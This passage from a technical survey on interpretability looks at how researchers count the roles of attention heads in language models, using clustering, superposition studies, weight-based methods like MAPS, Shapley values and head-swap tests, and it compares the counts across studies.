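For each head, they took the ten features with the highest shares, read the texts that most activated those features, and judged whether the ten had a common theme.

| The ten features | Heads |
|---|---|
| All related | 14 |
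| All related except one or two | 8 |
| In two clear categories | 4 |
| More varied | 118 |

Only 14 of the 144 heads are candidates for having a single role, so an estimated 90% at least have several unrelated roles. If we also count the eight heads with minor exceptions as having one role, the estimate falls to 85%.

To check that the features reflect what heads do, Kissane and colleagues tested head 10.2 without the autoencoder. Its top features suggested that it both copies digits from earlier text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. They wrote prompts for each job and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Ablating head 10.2 did the most damage on both sets of prompts. This confirms both jobs for head 10.2, but they did not run this test for the other 143 heads.

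Kissane and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, because a head whose top ten features look alike may have another role further down the list. Missed roles would make the figure too low, but it could also be too high if roles are defined too narrowly. All ten features of head 5.10 respond to the general context of a text and promote words that suit it. The annotator labelled the head as having several roles because some of the contexts were unrelated, but the researchers say it could also count as a single "context" head. A narrow enough definition would give nearly every head many roles. The researchers found hundreds of induction features that each predict one particular token, such as "board", but nobody would say that an induction head has hundreds of roles.

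The survey also says little about roles that need several heads, since it deliberately looked at features that rely mostly on one.

If the estimate is roughly right, the 144 heads have at least 14 + 2 × 130 = 274 roles, counting a role once for each head that has it. Clustering can record only 144 of these. The number of distinct roles could be well below 144, if many heads share the same few roles, or well above it, which clustering 144 heads could not show.

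Even the heads in the circuit for sentences about Mary and John may be more complex than their labels suggest. *Beyond Components* (2025) split heads into orthogonal directions and found that the name movers contain several overlapping subfunctions.

### The same heads on broader text

A head with several roles can appear to have only one when researchers study it on a single task. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for viewing what a head does across a wide range of text. They try it on heads from Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic.

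Earlier work had found that one head in an early layer helps the model keep track of line length. It attends from each line break to the one before. Luger and colleagues found that, on broad text, the head does two other things. When the tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", the head attends from the second part to the first. It does the same for long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three behaviours when projected onto their main directions of variation. Few of the examples they looked at fell outside these three behaviours.

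If a head has three jobs, one of which involves line breaks, clustering might group it with other line-break heads on one collection of texts and with different heads on a collection full of dates. Neither grouping would show that the head has three jobs.

Luger and colleagues got a different result for a second head, which earlier work had described as selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. In the examples they examined, the head attended to whatever the model had marked as relevant and copied it, whether an answer, a sentiment label or a speaker's name. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud. Their best guess is that the head has one broad role, but they are not fully convinced, partly because they don't have a description precise enough to test against new examples.

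Features that mark relevance, such as "correct answer", are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but this head's key matrix maps them close together, so the head treats them alike. If Luger and colleagues had grouped the head's inputs by their cosine similarity in the residual stream, they would have counted many roles where there may be only one.

In a third case, controlled prompts gave a much clearer result than ordinary text. The researchers wrote 185 sentences of the form "five cities are all cities in a country", with one foreign city in each. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other cities. But many of the ordinary texts on which the head was most active did not clearly fit this pattern, and some weren't about places at all.

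### One computation that needs two heads

The opposite problem arises when no single head can do a job. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, give an example in which the right computation is known. They trained small transformers on sequences from a process with three hidden states and three tokens. To predict the next token, the model has to estimate the current hidden state from the tokens so far. In their analysis, a token $n$ places back should affect this estimate in proportion to

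$$(1 - 3x)^n$$

where $x$ is the probability of moving from one hidden state to a particular other one. For $x = 0.15$, the factor is 0.55 for the previous token, 0.30 for the one before and 0.17 for the next, which a single head can match with its attention weights. For $x = 0.5$, the factors are −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on. One head can't produce this pattern, because attention weights are never negative and the head has only one OV map with which to turn a given token into an output.

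With one head, the model represented the hidden state incompletely and made worse predictions. With two, it learned the expected solution, in which one head handles the positive terms and the other the negative ones, so they write opposite vectors for the same token. Signed clustering would tend to separate the heads. However, the computation requires the sum of their outputs, and neither output alone is a usable estimate of the hidden state. One could still defend a count of two, since one head adds evidence and the other subtracts it.

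The sum constrains the individual heads surprisingly little. Suppose two heads in a layer have the same attention weights and their OV maps are $M_1$ and $M_2$. Together they write

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,(M_1 + M_2)\,x_j$$

If we add any matrix $E$ to the first map and subtract it from the second, the total stays the same. The new maps must still fit through each head's 64-dimensional bottleneck, which is possible if the two jobs together need no more than 64 dimensions. For orthogonal vectors $a$ and $b$ of equal length, all these pairs of heads have the same effect on the model:

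| First head writes | Second head writes | Sum | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $b$ | $a + b$ | 0 |
| $0.5a + 0.5b$ | $0.5a + 0.5b$ | $a + b$ | 1 |
| $2.5a - 1.5b$ | $-1.5a + 2.5b$ | $a + b$ | −0.88 |

An analyst would count one role in the second row and two in the others. Unlike a change of coordinates inside a head, this exchange also changes the outputs that the heads write. Less work can be exchanged between heads that attend to different tokens.

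*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) examined how trained models distribute roles across heads. Its models learned to predict sequences governed by several hidden factors that change independently, with a known correct update for each factor. The models represented the factors in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) also found for independent factors. Despite this separation, the models did not always use one head per factor. In some cases several heads combined to update one factor, or one head contributed to several. The outcome depended on the process that generated the data, the number of heads and the course of training.

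To recover the computation when single heads look meaningless, the study introduces a quantity called effective subspace attention. It combines each head's attention with what the head's OV map writes into the subspace for one factor, and adds up the heads. In a simplified version, head $h$ multiplies a token's information about the factor by a number $c_h$, and the effective attention from position $i$ to position $j$ is

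$$\sum_h c_h \, a_{ij}^{(h)}$$

For example, suppose the correct update gives the previous token a weight of 0.5. One model might have a head that attends to that token with weight 0.5 and $c = 1$, and a second head that attends to it with weight 0.9 but writes nothing into this subspace ($c = 0$). Another model might have heads with weights of 0.3 and 0.4, and $c$ values of 1 and 0.5 respectively. Their attention patterns differ, but the effective attention is 0.5 in both models. Effective attention can also be negative, as the process with alternating signs requires.

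### How often language models spread a role over heads

Nobody knows the correct computation for ordinary text, so researchers must infer the units of work from the model. Many suspect attention superposition, in which a layer carries out more units of work than it has heads by spreading some of that work over several heads. Small models can learn to do this. *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes two heads that together solve, with perfect accuracy, a task that requires information from several tokens. The token a head attends to also shows that certain other tokens are absent, because the head would have attended to those first if they were present.

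He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, looked for units spread over several heads in Pythia-160M, a small language model with 12 heads per layer. They trained a replacement for each attention layer, made up of about 6,000 much simpler heads, which serve as the units. Each unit writes in only one direction, and only 64 are active at any token. They then measured how much each original head contributes to each unit, and counted the heads needed to account for 90% of the unit.

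| Original heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| One | About half |
| Two | About a quarter |
| Three | About an eighth |
| More than three | About an eighth |

Roughly half the units are spread over several heads. The paper's main text puts the share at about 25%, but that figure fits only the units that need three or more heads. The share depends on the 90% cut-off, since a unit that gets 85% of its output from one head counts as needing two heads.

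The number of units is not the number of roles either. Three separate units in one layer are all labeled "abbreviations in parentheses". Luger and colleagues point out that methods limited to one output direction per unit split a job like copying, which needs many directions, into many units.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested superposition in another way in *Progress on Attention*. They trained a replacement layer with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Each feature moves information using its own weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and more of the features attended between seemingly unrelated tokens. Some loss was expected, because a restricted model nearly always does worse than a flexible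 one, but the size of the loss suggests that single heads are often the wrong units. Jermyn and colleagues present the work as preliminary and call the result a "moderate update" towards superposition.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. It splits the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. Training favours a split in which only a few pieces matter for any given input and the rest can be removed in any combination, even one chosen to do the most damage. A piece of a layer's query matrix can span all the heads in that layer, and every query or key piece the paper shows for the second layer spans more than one head.

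Bushnaq and colleagues say this is weak evidence by itself, because a piece can have some weight in a head without doing anything important there. So they ablated query pieces in that layer. One head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several others attend to recent tokens less strongly. Removing one query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all of these heads, while removing any other had no noticeable effect. The heads therefore rely on the same query piece to attend to recent tokens.

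These heads don't appear to share much else, since the subspaces they read from and write to overlapped about as much as random ones would. Grouping heads by output similarity would therefore tend to separate them, even though one piece of the model directs the attention of them all. We could call this one role, "copy what came just before", or several roles that move different information. The main previous-token head also attends to punctuation further back, using a key piece that affects nearly every head in the layer, so it has more than one role and shares both with other heads.

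Luger and colleagues set a stricter standard. They want a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any head alone but clear when several are viewed together. They suspect that some roles are spread over heads in this way, but wrote in May 2026 that they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". Attention to recent tokens doesn't obviously qualify, because it is recognisable in the main previous-token head alone.

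Induction is the best case for treating heads as units. Jermyn and colleagues found that their induction features relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction. In Pythia-160M, one head contributed more than four times as much to induction as any other. But He and colleagues also found a unit that predicts "you" by induction and is split almost equally between that head and another in the same layer. Clustering has a chance of finding a real group where several heads each perform a whole role, as induction heads often do.

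### Overlapping groups

An obvious repair is to let a head belong to more than one group. Soft clustering replaces each head's single label with a set of weights. The three heads that write $a$, $b$ and $a + b$ would have these:

| Head | Weight on job 1 | Weight on job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 1 |

The table has a column for each of the two jobs, and no tie-break is needed. Some methods make each head's weights add up to 1, so the third head would get 0.5 for each job. That format is suitable when a head belongs to one of two groups and we don't know which, but unrestricted weights are better for a head that belongs fully to both.

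But another description fits the outputs equally well. We could take $a$ and $a + b$ as the two basic jobs and describe the second head as doing the second job minus the first. We can rule this out by forbidding negative weights and requiring each basic job to be the output of some actual head, which leaves only $a$ and $b$. This assumes that every job has a head that does only that job, which is doubtful in GPT-2 small if only 14 of its heads are candidates for having a single role.

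An alternative is to cluster individual outputs instead of heads. The analyst records each head's output at many tokens, clusters these outputs, and assigns each head to every group that contains any of its outputs. The head that tracks line breaks, years and split words could then appear in three groups. This works for heads that switch between roles, but a head that performs two roles at the same token still produces one mixed vector.

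The mixtures that Jermyn and colleagues learned are an example of soft membership, with the weights attached to features. Each feature has a list of the heads it uses, which can include many heads, and many features can share a head. When they grouped features with similar lists, they found meaningful groups, including one for induction, one for predicting delimiters and one for induction in computer code.

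The lists did not show how many groups there are. Jermyn and colleagues ran k-means with many different numbers of groups and always found a smooth range of group sizes, from a few large groups to many small ones, with no break between types. Soft clustering allows a head to have more than one role, but the analyst still has to choose how finely to divide the heads' work into roles.

Allowing groups to overlap also doesn't help much when heads perform a role only through the sum of their outputs. If two heads write $2.5a - 1.5b$ and $-1.5a + 2.5b$, neither specializes in $a$ or $b$, so there is no specialist to build a group around. The analyst would have to know which heads to combine and add their outputs before comparing anything.

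## Counting roles by what heads do

A researcher can describe a role and measure how well each head fits the description, instead of comparing the heads' outputs with each other. The measurement can use where the head attends, what its weights can write, or what the model loses when the head is removed. This method allows a head to have several roles or none. The drawback is that someone usually has to list the roles first, and the count can't exceed the length of the list.

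### Where heads attend

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* sorts the 1,088 heads of five Pythia language models by their attention during a copying task. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten other words and the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. The study averages each head's attention from the last position to three places:

| Label | Attention to | Threshold |
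|---|---|---|
| Previous token | The token just before | 0.20 |
| First token | The start of the text | 0.30 |
| Induction | The earlier occurrence of the current token | 0.15 |

A head gets a label if its score for that label passes the threshold and the score divided by the threshold is at least 1.5 times the next highest such ratio. If no score meets both conditions, the head counts as "diffuse" when its attention has an entropy of at least 3 bits, equivalent to spreading attention equally over eight tokens. Otherwise it gets the label with the highest score, provided that score passes its threshold.

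This rule can return only four labels, so it can't measure how many roles there are, but it can measure the share of heads with each label. The share of first-token heads rises from 35% in the smallest model to 67% in the largest, while the share of previous-token heads falls from 23% to 4%.

The label "induction" is misleading here, because an induction head attends to the token after the earlier occurrence, not to the occurrence itself. About 27 heads have the label, based on the published percentages, but 100 heads give a weight of at least 0.15 to the token that an induction head would attend to.

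Halving or doubling the thresholds changes between 7% and 35% of the labels. Even with fixed thresholds, only 77% to 87% of heads keep their label when the researchers draw new words. Conclusions about whole groups are more stable. The study tried five threshold settings in each of the five models, and in all 25 combinations first-token heads were significantly under-represented in the core of the copying circuit. Previous-token heads were over-represented in all 25, significantly in 20.

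Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, uses six attention patterns and a relative score called selectivity. This is a head's attention to the target position divided by what the position would get if the head attended evenly to the whole text. The number of induction heads in Pythia 1B, which has 128 heads, depends heavily on the cut-off:

| Minimum selectivity | Induction heads |
|---|---|
| Above the 99th percentile for random target positions | 33 |
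| 10 | 11 |
| 30 | 6 |
| 50 | 3 |

Xu checks the cut-off by ablation on a model that, when intact, solves only 81 of the 2,000 test sequences (4.05%). Removing the three heads above 50 does 94% of the damage that removing a larger set does. This seems to justify stopping at three, but the other 6% is only about five sequences. For another model, OLMo 1B, the whole test depends on 20 correct answers.

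The cut-offs are also hard to translate into attention weights. The printed formula limits selectivity to at most the number of tokens in the text, which is 256 in this test. Yet Xu reports values above a million for attention to the previous token, so the program probably divides by something other than what the formula shows.

In four of Xu's models, at least 70% of heads have first-token attention as their strongest pattern. Labeling each head only by its strongest pattern would hide most of the induction heads in those models, so Xu counts every head that passes the threshold for induction, whatever other patterns it shows.

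Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, had already made this a general rule for BERT. For each role they define the set $S$ of tokens that a head with that role should attend to. In a text of $n$ tokens, a head's score at token $i$ is its average attention to the set divided by its average attention to all tokens:

$$\beta_i = \frac{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} a_{ij}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} a_{ij}} = \frac{n}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} a_{ij}$$

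They compute the score on 1,000 texts and test whether the mean score exceeds 3. Each role has its own test, so a head can pass more than one. The four broad roles are attending to nearby tokens, to grammatically related words, to tokens in the same sentence, and to the delimiters that BERT adds around sentences. Splitting three of these gives nine narrower roles.

About 73% of heads passed the test for delimiters, and only 9% passed none of the tests. One head had eight of the nine narrower roles. These roles may overlap, because grammatically related words are often neighbours. On average, 71% of the heads with a grammatical role also had the nearby-token role.

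With 1,000 texts, borderline test results are rare wherever the threshold is, so finding hardly any does not support a threshold of 3, although Pande and colleagues take it as support. If a head's score has a standard deviation of 3 across texts, its mean has a standard error of only 0.095, so a mean of 3.2 passes and a mean of 2.8 clearly fails. The test shows whether a head's mean score is above or below 3, but not whether heads fall into two groups.

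The same threshold is also much stricter for some roles than for others. Take a text of 50 tokens, divided into two sentences of about equal length:

| Role | Tokens in the set | Share of attention needed for a score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiters | 3 | 18% |
| Nearby tokens | 5 | 30% |
| Same sentence | 25 | 150% |

A head can give at most 100% of its attention, so 150% is impossible. Using sentences of unequal length doesn't remove the problem, because the highest possible score, averaged over all tokens, is still about 2. Pande and colleagues report same-sentence heads, so their program must have computed something slightly different, perhaps by counting padding as part of the text.

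### What the weights can write

A head's weights determine what it would write for any token it attended to, so researchers can look for roles without running the model. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, do this with a method called MAPS. Let $e_s$ be the vector that encodes token $s$ at the start of the model, and $u_t$ the vector that the model's final matrix uses to score token $t$. If a head attended only to $s$ and nothing else processed its output, it would change the score of $t$ by

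$$M_{st} = u_t^T W_O W_V e_s$$

For a relation $R$, such as country to capital, Elhelo and Geva collect a set $D_R$ of token pairs and compute the share of pairs for which the head strongly promotes the right answer:

$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbf{1}\left[\,t \text{ is among the } k \text{ tokens with the highest } M_{s\cdot}\right]$$

A head counts as implementing the relation if $\phi_R$ is at least 15%. For most relations, $k$ is 10, or 25 in the Llama 3.1 models, which have a larger vocabulary. With 100 countries and $k = 10$, a country-to-capital head must have the right capital among its top ten tokens for at least 15 countries.

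This score doesn't depend on a head's internal coordinates, whereas the cosine between raw outputs does. Like the logit lens, it treats two heads as alike if they promote the same tokens, even when they write in different directions.

Elhelo and Geva tested 20 relations in six language models. In Llama-3.1 8B, when each head attended only to the word in question, the scores for most relations correlated at 0.71 to 0.95 with what the heads promoted on real prompts. With normal attention, most correlations stayed high, but the one for "word to last letter" fell from 0.67 to 0.36.

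Ablations gave stronger evidence. In Pythia 12B, removing the country-to-capital heads cut accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0%, while removing random heads left it at 95%. Removing the country-to-capital heads did not lower accuracy on control tasks. The heads that turn adjectives into comparatives were less specialised. Removing them cut accuracy on comparatives from 91% to 20%, but also cut accuracy on control tasks from 92% to 63%.

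The count still depends on $k$, the 15% threshold and the list of relations. Scores for a relation vary widely across heads, and no small group of high scorers stands apart from the rest, so there is no obvious place to put the threshold. Each relation also has an opposite, in which the head suppresses the right answer, so the list has 20 or 40 roles depending on whether opposites count separately. Of the heads with at least one relation, 38% in GPT-2 xl and 11% in Llama-3.1 70B had relations from more than one of four broad categories.

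MAPS also ignores the QK map, so it can't separate heads that copy in the same way but attend to different tokens. In GPT-2 small, MAPS found all the known name movers and negative name movers, plus 25 other heads that copy or suppress names. Those 25 may do so in other tasks, or may rarely attend to names.

Elhelo and Geva also tried working without a list. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o the tokens that each of 2,224 heads affects most, and it described a pattern for 62% of the heads. In a human check, it was right 80% of the time about whether a pattern existed. But to count roles from these descriptions, someone must decide which ones match. For example, a head that maps "day" to "month" and "month" to "year" could be counted as having one role or two.

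*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* needs no list of jobs, because it compares the weights of two heads directly. Each weight matrix of a head in GPT-2 small defines a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. If the columns of $A$ and $B$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two such subspaces, the projection kernel is

$$\mathrm{PK} = \|A^T B\|_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

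The first angle $\theta_1$ is the smallest between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The result is 64 for identical subspaces, 20 for subspaces that share exactly 20 directions and are otherwise perpendicular, and 0 for perpendicular subspaces.

For random subspaces, the study's formulas give an average of $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$ and a standard deviation of about 0.11. A value of 6 would therefore be about six standard deviations above chance, even though the two heads would share less than a tenth of their dimensions. As with cosines, an above-chance value is not enough to show that two heads share a role.

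The study tested the kernel on the classes from the circuit for names, with some extra heads added. A pair of heads from the same class had a higher kernel value than a random other pair about 81% of the time. But same-class pairs are rare; the induction class, for example, supplies only 15 of 10,296 pairs. The average area under the precision–recall curve was only 0.047, which means that most of the pairs ranked near the top were not from the class being tested. This was still the best result among the five measures compared.

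A threshold low enough to join most same-class heads would therefore join many other pairs too. Some of those pairs may share a role, because 108 of the 144 heads have no label, and the test for one class counts pairs from every other class as errors. The kernel also can't detect a change of sign. If one head's output matrix is the negative of another's, their output subspaces are identical and the kernel is 64, although the heads may push the prediction in opposite directions.

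### What the model loses without a head

Heads can also be compared by how much they matter for different tasks. Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, measure this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. Imagine switching on a model's heads one at a time in random order and recording how much accuracy rises when head $h$ joins. The Shapley value is the average rise over all $|Q|$ orders:

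$$\phi_h = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{A \in Q} \left[V(A \cup \{h\}) - V(A)\right]$$

Here $A$ is the set of heads already switched on, and $V$ is the accuracy with that set. The task was to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, and it covered 67 English constructions. Each construction therefore had a profile of 144 numbers for BERT, one per head, and another profile for the related model RoBERTa.

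Fekete and Bjerva then clustered the 67 constructions, not the heads. They used k-means with ten groups, a number they chose using a plot of how tightly the groups fit and because it was small enough to study in depth. Six of the ten groups had a clear counterpart in the other model. To test the groups in BERT, they removed the ten heads most important for one construction and measured the damage to the others. In three of the six groups, the damage was significantly greater for constructions inside the group than for those outside it.

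BERT's groups are not very stable. When Fekete and Bjerva repeated the clustering 100 times, the new groups matched the original ones with an average purity of 0.50, compared with 0.28 for random groups. Purity is the share of items that belong to the most common original group within their new group. RoBERTa's groups matched BERT's original groups slightly better, at 0.53. RoBERTa's own groups were more stable, at 0.77.

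The same table could be used to cluster heads, with each head's 67 values as its profile. Heads with similar profiles would matter for the same constructions, but they might do different steps of the same computation. In the circuit for names, for example, the S-inhibition heads and the name movers could have similar profiles because the answer depends on both.

A Shapley value also doesn't show why a head matters. Suppose two heads together raise accuracy from 0 to 1. If either head is enough, the first one added gets all the credit, and each is first half the time. If both are needed, the second one added gets all the credit, and each is second half the time. If each head contributes half, it gets half the credit in either order. Each head's Shapley value is 0.5 in all three cases.

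To save computation, Fekete and Bjerva measured contributions only while at least half of the heads were on. On average, about a quarter of the other heads are then off, so two heads that can substitute for each other would score about 0.25 each, and two heads that need each other would score about 0.75 each. But a head that independently adds 0.25 would get the same score as a substitute.

### Labels from cognitive science

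In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from eight functions that cognitive scientists use to describe human thinking: retrieval, knowledge recall, understanding of meaning, understanding of grammar, calculation, logical reasoning, inference and decision-making. They had GPT-4o break reasoning problems into smaller questions and label each with one function. After human checks, 3,402 of these questions remained.

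They recorded every head's output while a model answered these questions, and trained a classifier to predict the function from the outputs. A head's importance for a function is the average of its output multiplied by the gradient of the classifier's score for that function. This measures how much the classifier relies on the head. A head that only detects digits could therefore score highly for calculation even if it does no calculation.

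The number of heads each function seems to use depends on the cut-off. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, a fixed importance cut-off gives inference 35 heads (3.42%), the fewest of any function. When Ma and colleagues instead cut each function's ranking at the bend in its curve, inference has 139 heads and calculation has 59. They interpret this gap as a difference in complexity, but under the fixed cut-off inference has fewer heads than calculation.

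Suppressing the selected heads usually did far more damage than suppressing random ones. When the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B were suppressed, only 8% of answers to retrieval questions stayed close to the original, compared with 85% for random heads. Whether retrieval and recall are separate roles in this model is less clear. On recall questions, 33% of answers stayed close to the original when the retrieval heads were suppressed and 38% when the recall heads were, although another measure of answer quality fell further with the recall heads suppressed. The separation was clearer in Qwen3-8B, where the figures were 58% with the retrieval heads suppressed and 30% with the recall heads suppressed.

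There are eight functions because Ma and colleagues chose that number. They note that the list may be incomplete and that a head may serve several functions, although they assume in their framework that each head serves only one.

### Swapping one head for another

If two heads have the same role, one should be able to replace the other. A direct test for heads A and B could go as follows.

1. Choose texts on which A matters and on which the rival explanations of what it does predict different outputs.
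2. Measure performance with A intact ($P_1$) and with A mean-ablated ($P_0$).
3. Replace A's written output with B's at the same token, and measure performance again ($P_s$).
4. If this fails, use separate texts to find the linear map $L$ that best turns B's outputs into A's, and repeat step 3 with the mapped output.
5. Repeat the whole test with the heads exchanged, and with a head that is known to do something else.

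The result of a swap is the share of the lost performance that it restores:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{P_s - P_0}{P_1 - P_0}$$

For example, if the model's preference for the right name is 3.0 with A intact, 1.0 without it and 2.8 after the swap, the recovery is 0.9. If ablating A does no harm, perhaps because backups take over, the recovery is undefined and the researcher has to ablate the backups too.

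The choice of texts matters most. An induction head and a positional head could both pass the test on periodic text, so some texts should break the pattern. For heads 5.1 and 5.5 of GPT-2 small, the texts should include some where only one token of the prefix matches.

A swap that works without a map, in both directions and on varied texts, is good evidence that the heads share a role. The evidence is weaker if the swap needs a map, because the map may be responsible for part of the result. For example, multiplying by −1 is a linear map, and it could turn a negative name mover into a name mover. If the texts have only two possible answers, a map can translate almost any output that differs between the two. The researcher should therefore fit the map on some names and test it on others.

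If B is in a later layer than A, it may read A's output, in which case B's output already contains the result of what A computed. Recording B's output while A is ablated avoids this.

Tang and colleagues came close to this test when they swapped heads between circuits that track objects in boxes, but they swapped groups of heads rather than individual ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether whole circuits are interchangeable. It extracted separate circuits for copying rare and common words. The circuits had different connections, but each also worked on the other words. The study then inserted the residual stream from a prompt with words of one frequency into a prompt with words of another. In the four larger models, this produced the first prompt's answer 96% to 99% of the time.

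The inserted vector came from the last position, late in the model, where the answer was already available. The experiment therefore shows that the models store the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but not that the same kind of head found it in both cases.

The study's control experiment would also be useful for tests that swap heads. The researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for the two rules. Their comparison of circuits detected the difference. Without such a control, a successful swap might only mean that the test can't distinguish between heads.

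### The counts side by side

The table includes some counts from studies described earlier. The projection kernel has no row because it gives a similarity for each pair of heads, not a count of roles.

| Study | Model | What was compared | Threshold or label set | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, circuit for names | Effects of interventions, attention and copying | Classes worked out by hand | 7 |
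| Guan and colleagues | BERT-large | Average attention | k-means with 4 groups | 4 |
| Pande and colleagues | BERT | Attention to sets of tokens | Score above 3, broad or narrow roles | 4 or 9 |
| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Five Pythia models | Attention while copying | 0.20, 0.30 and 0.15, plus "diffuse" | 4 |
| Xu | Seven models | Attention patterns | Six patterns, selectivity of at least 30 | Up to 6 |
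| Elhelo and Geva | Six language models | OV maps | 20 relations, 15% of pairs | Up to 20, or 40 with suppression |
| Fekete and Bjerva | BERT and RoBERTa | Constructions, by the heads they rely on | k-means with 10 groups | 10 groups of constructions |
| Ma and colleagues | Six language models | Head outputs, through a classifier | Eight cognitive functions | 8 |
| *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* | 17 models | Attention of 20 heads per model | Distance of 0.50 | 3 to 13 |

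More than one of these counts can be correct. Pande and colleagues' two counts for BERT, for example, come from the same model and the same kind of score, and the list of nine divides some of the four roles more finely.

The other rows count different kinds of things. In the sentence about Mary and John, a name mover attends from the last word to "Mary". MAPS labels such a head as copying names. In Xu's screen, its attention to "Mary" fits none of the six patterns, because "Mary" is not the first token, not close by, and not linked to an earlier occurrence of the last word. These results are compatible, because MAPS describes what the head writes, while Xu's screen checks whether it attends to particular places.

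Each count also describes particular trained models, and another training run might give a different count. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* trained up to 50 copies of small language models from different random starting points. It then matched each head to the most similar head in the same layer of each other copy, using the cosine similarity of their attention patterns. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity of the best matches was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Even perfect matches would not guarantee equal counts, because several heads in one copy can match the same head in another. If a layer's eight heads match only two heads in the other copy, the remaining six heads there could have roles that the first copy lacks.
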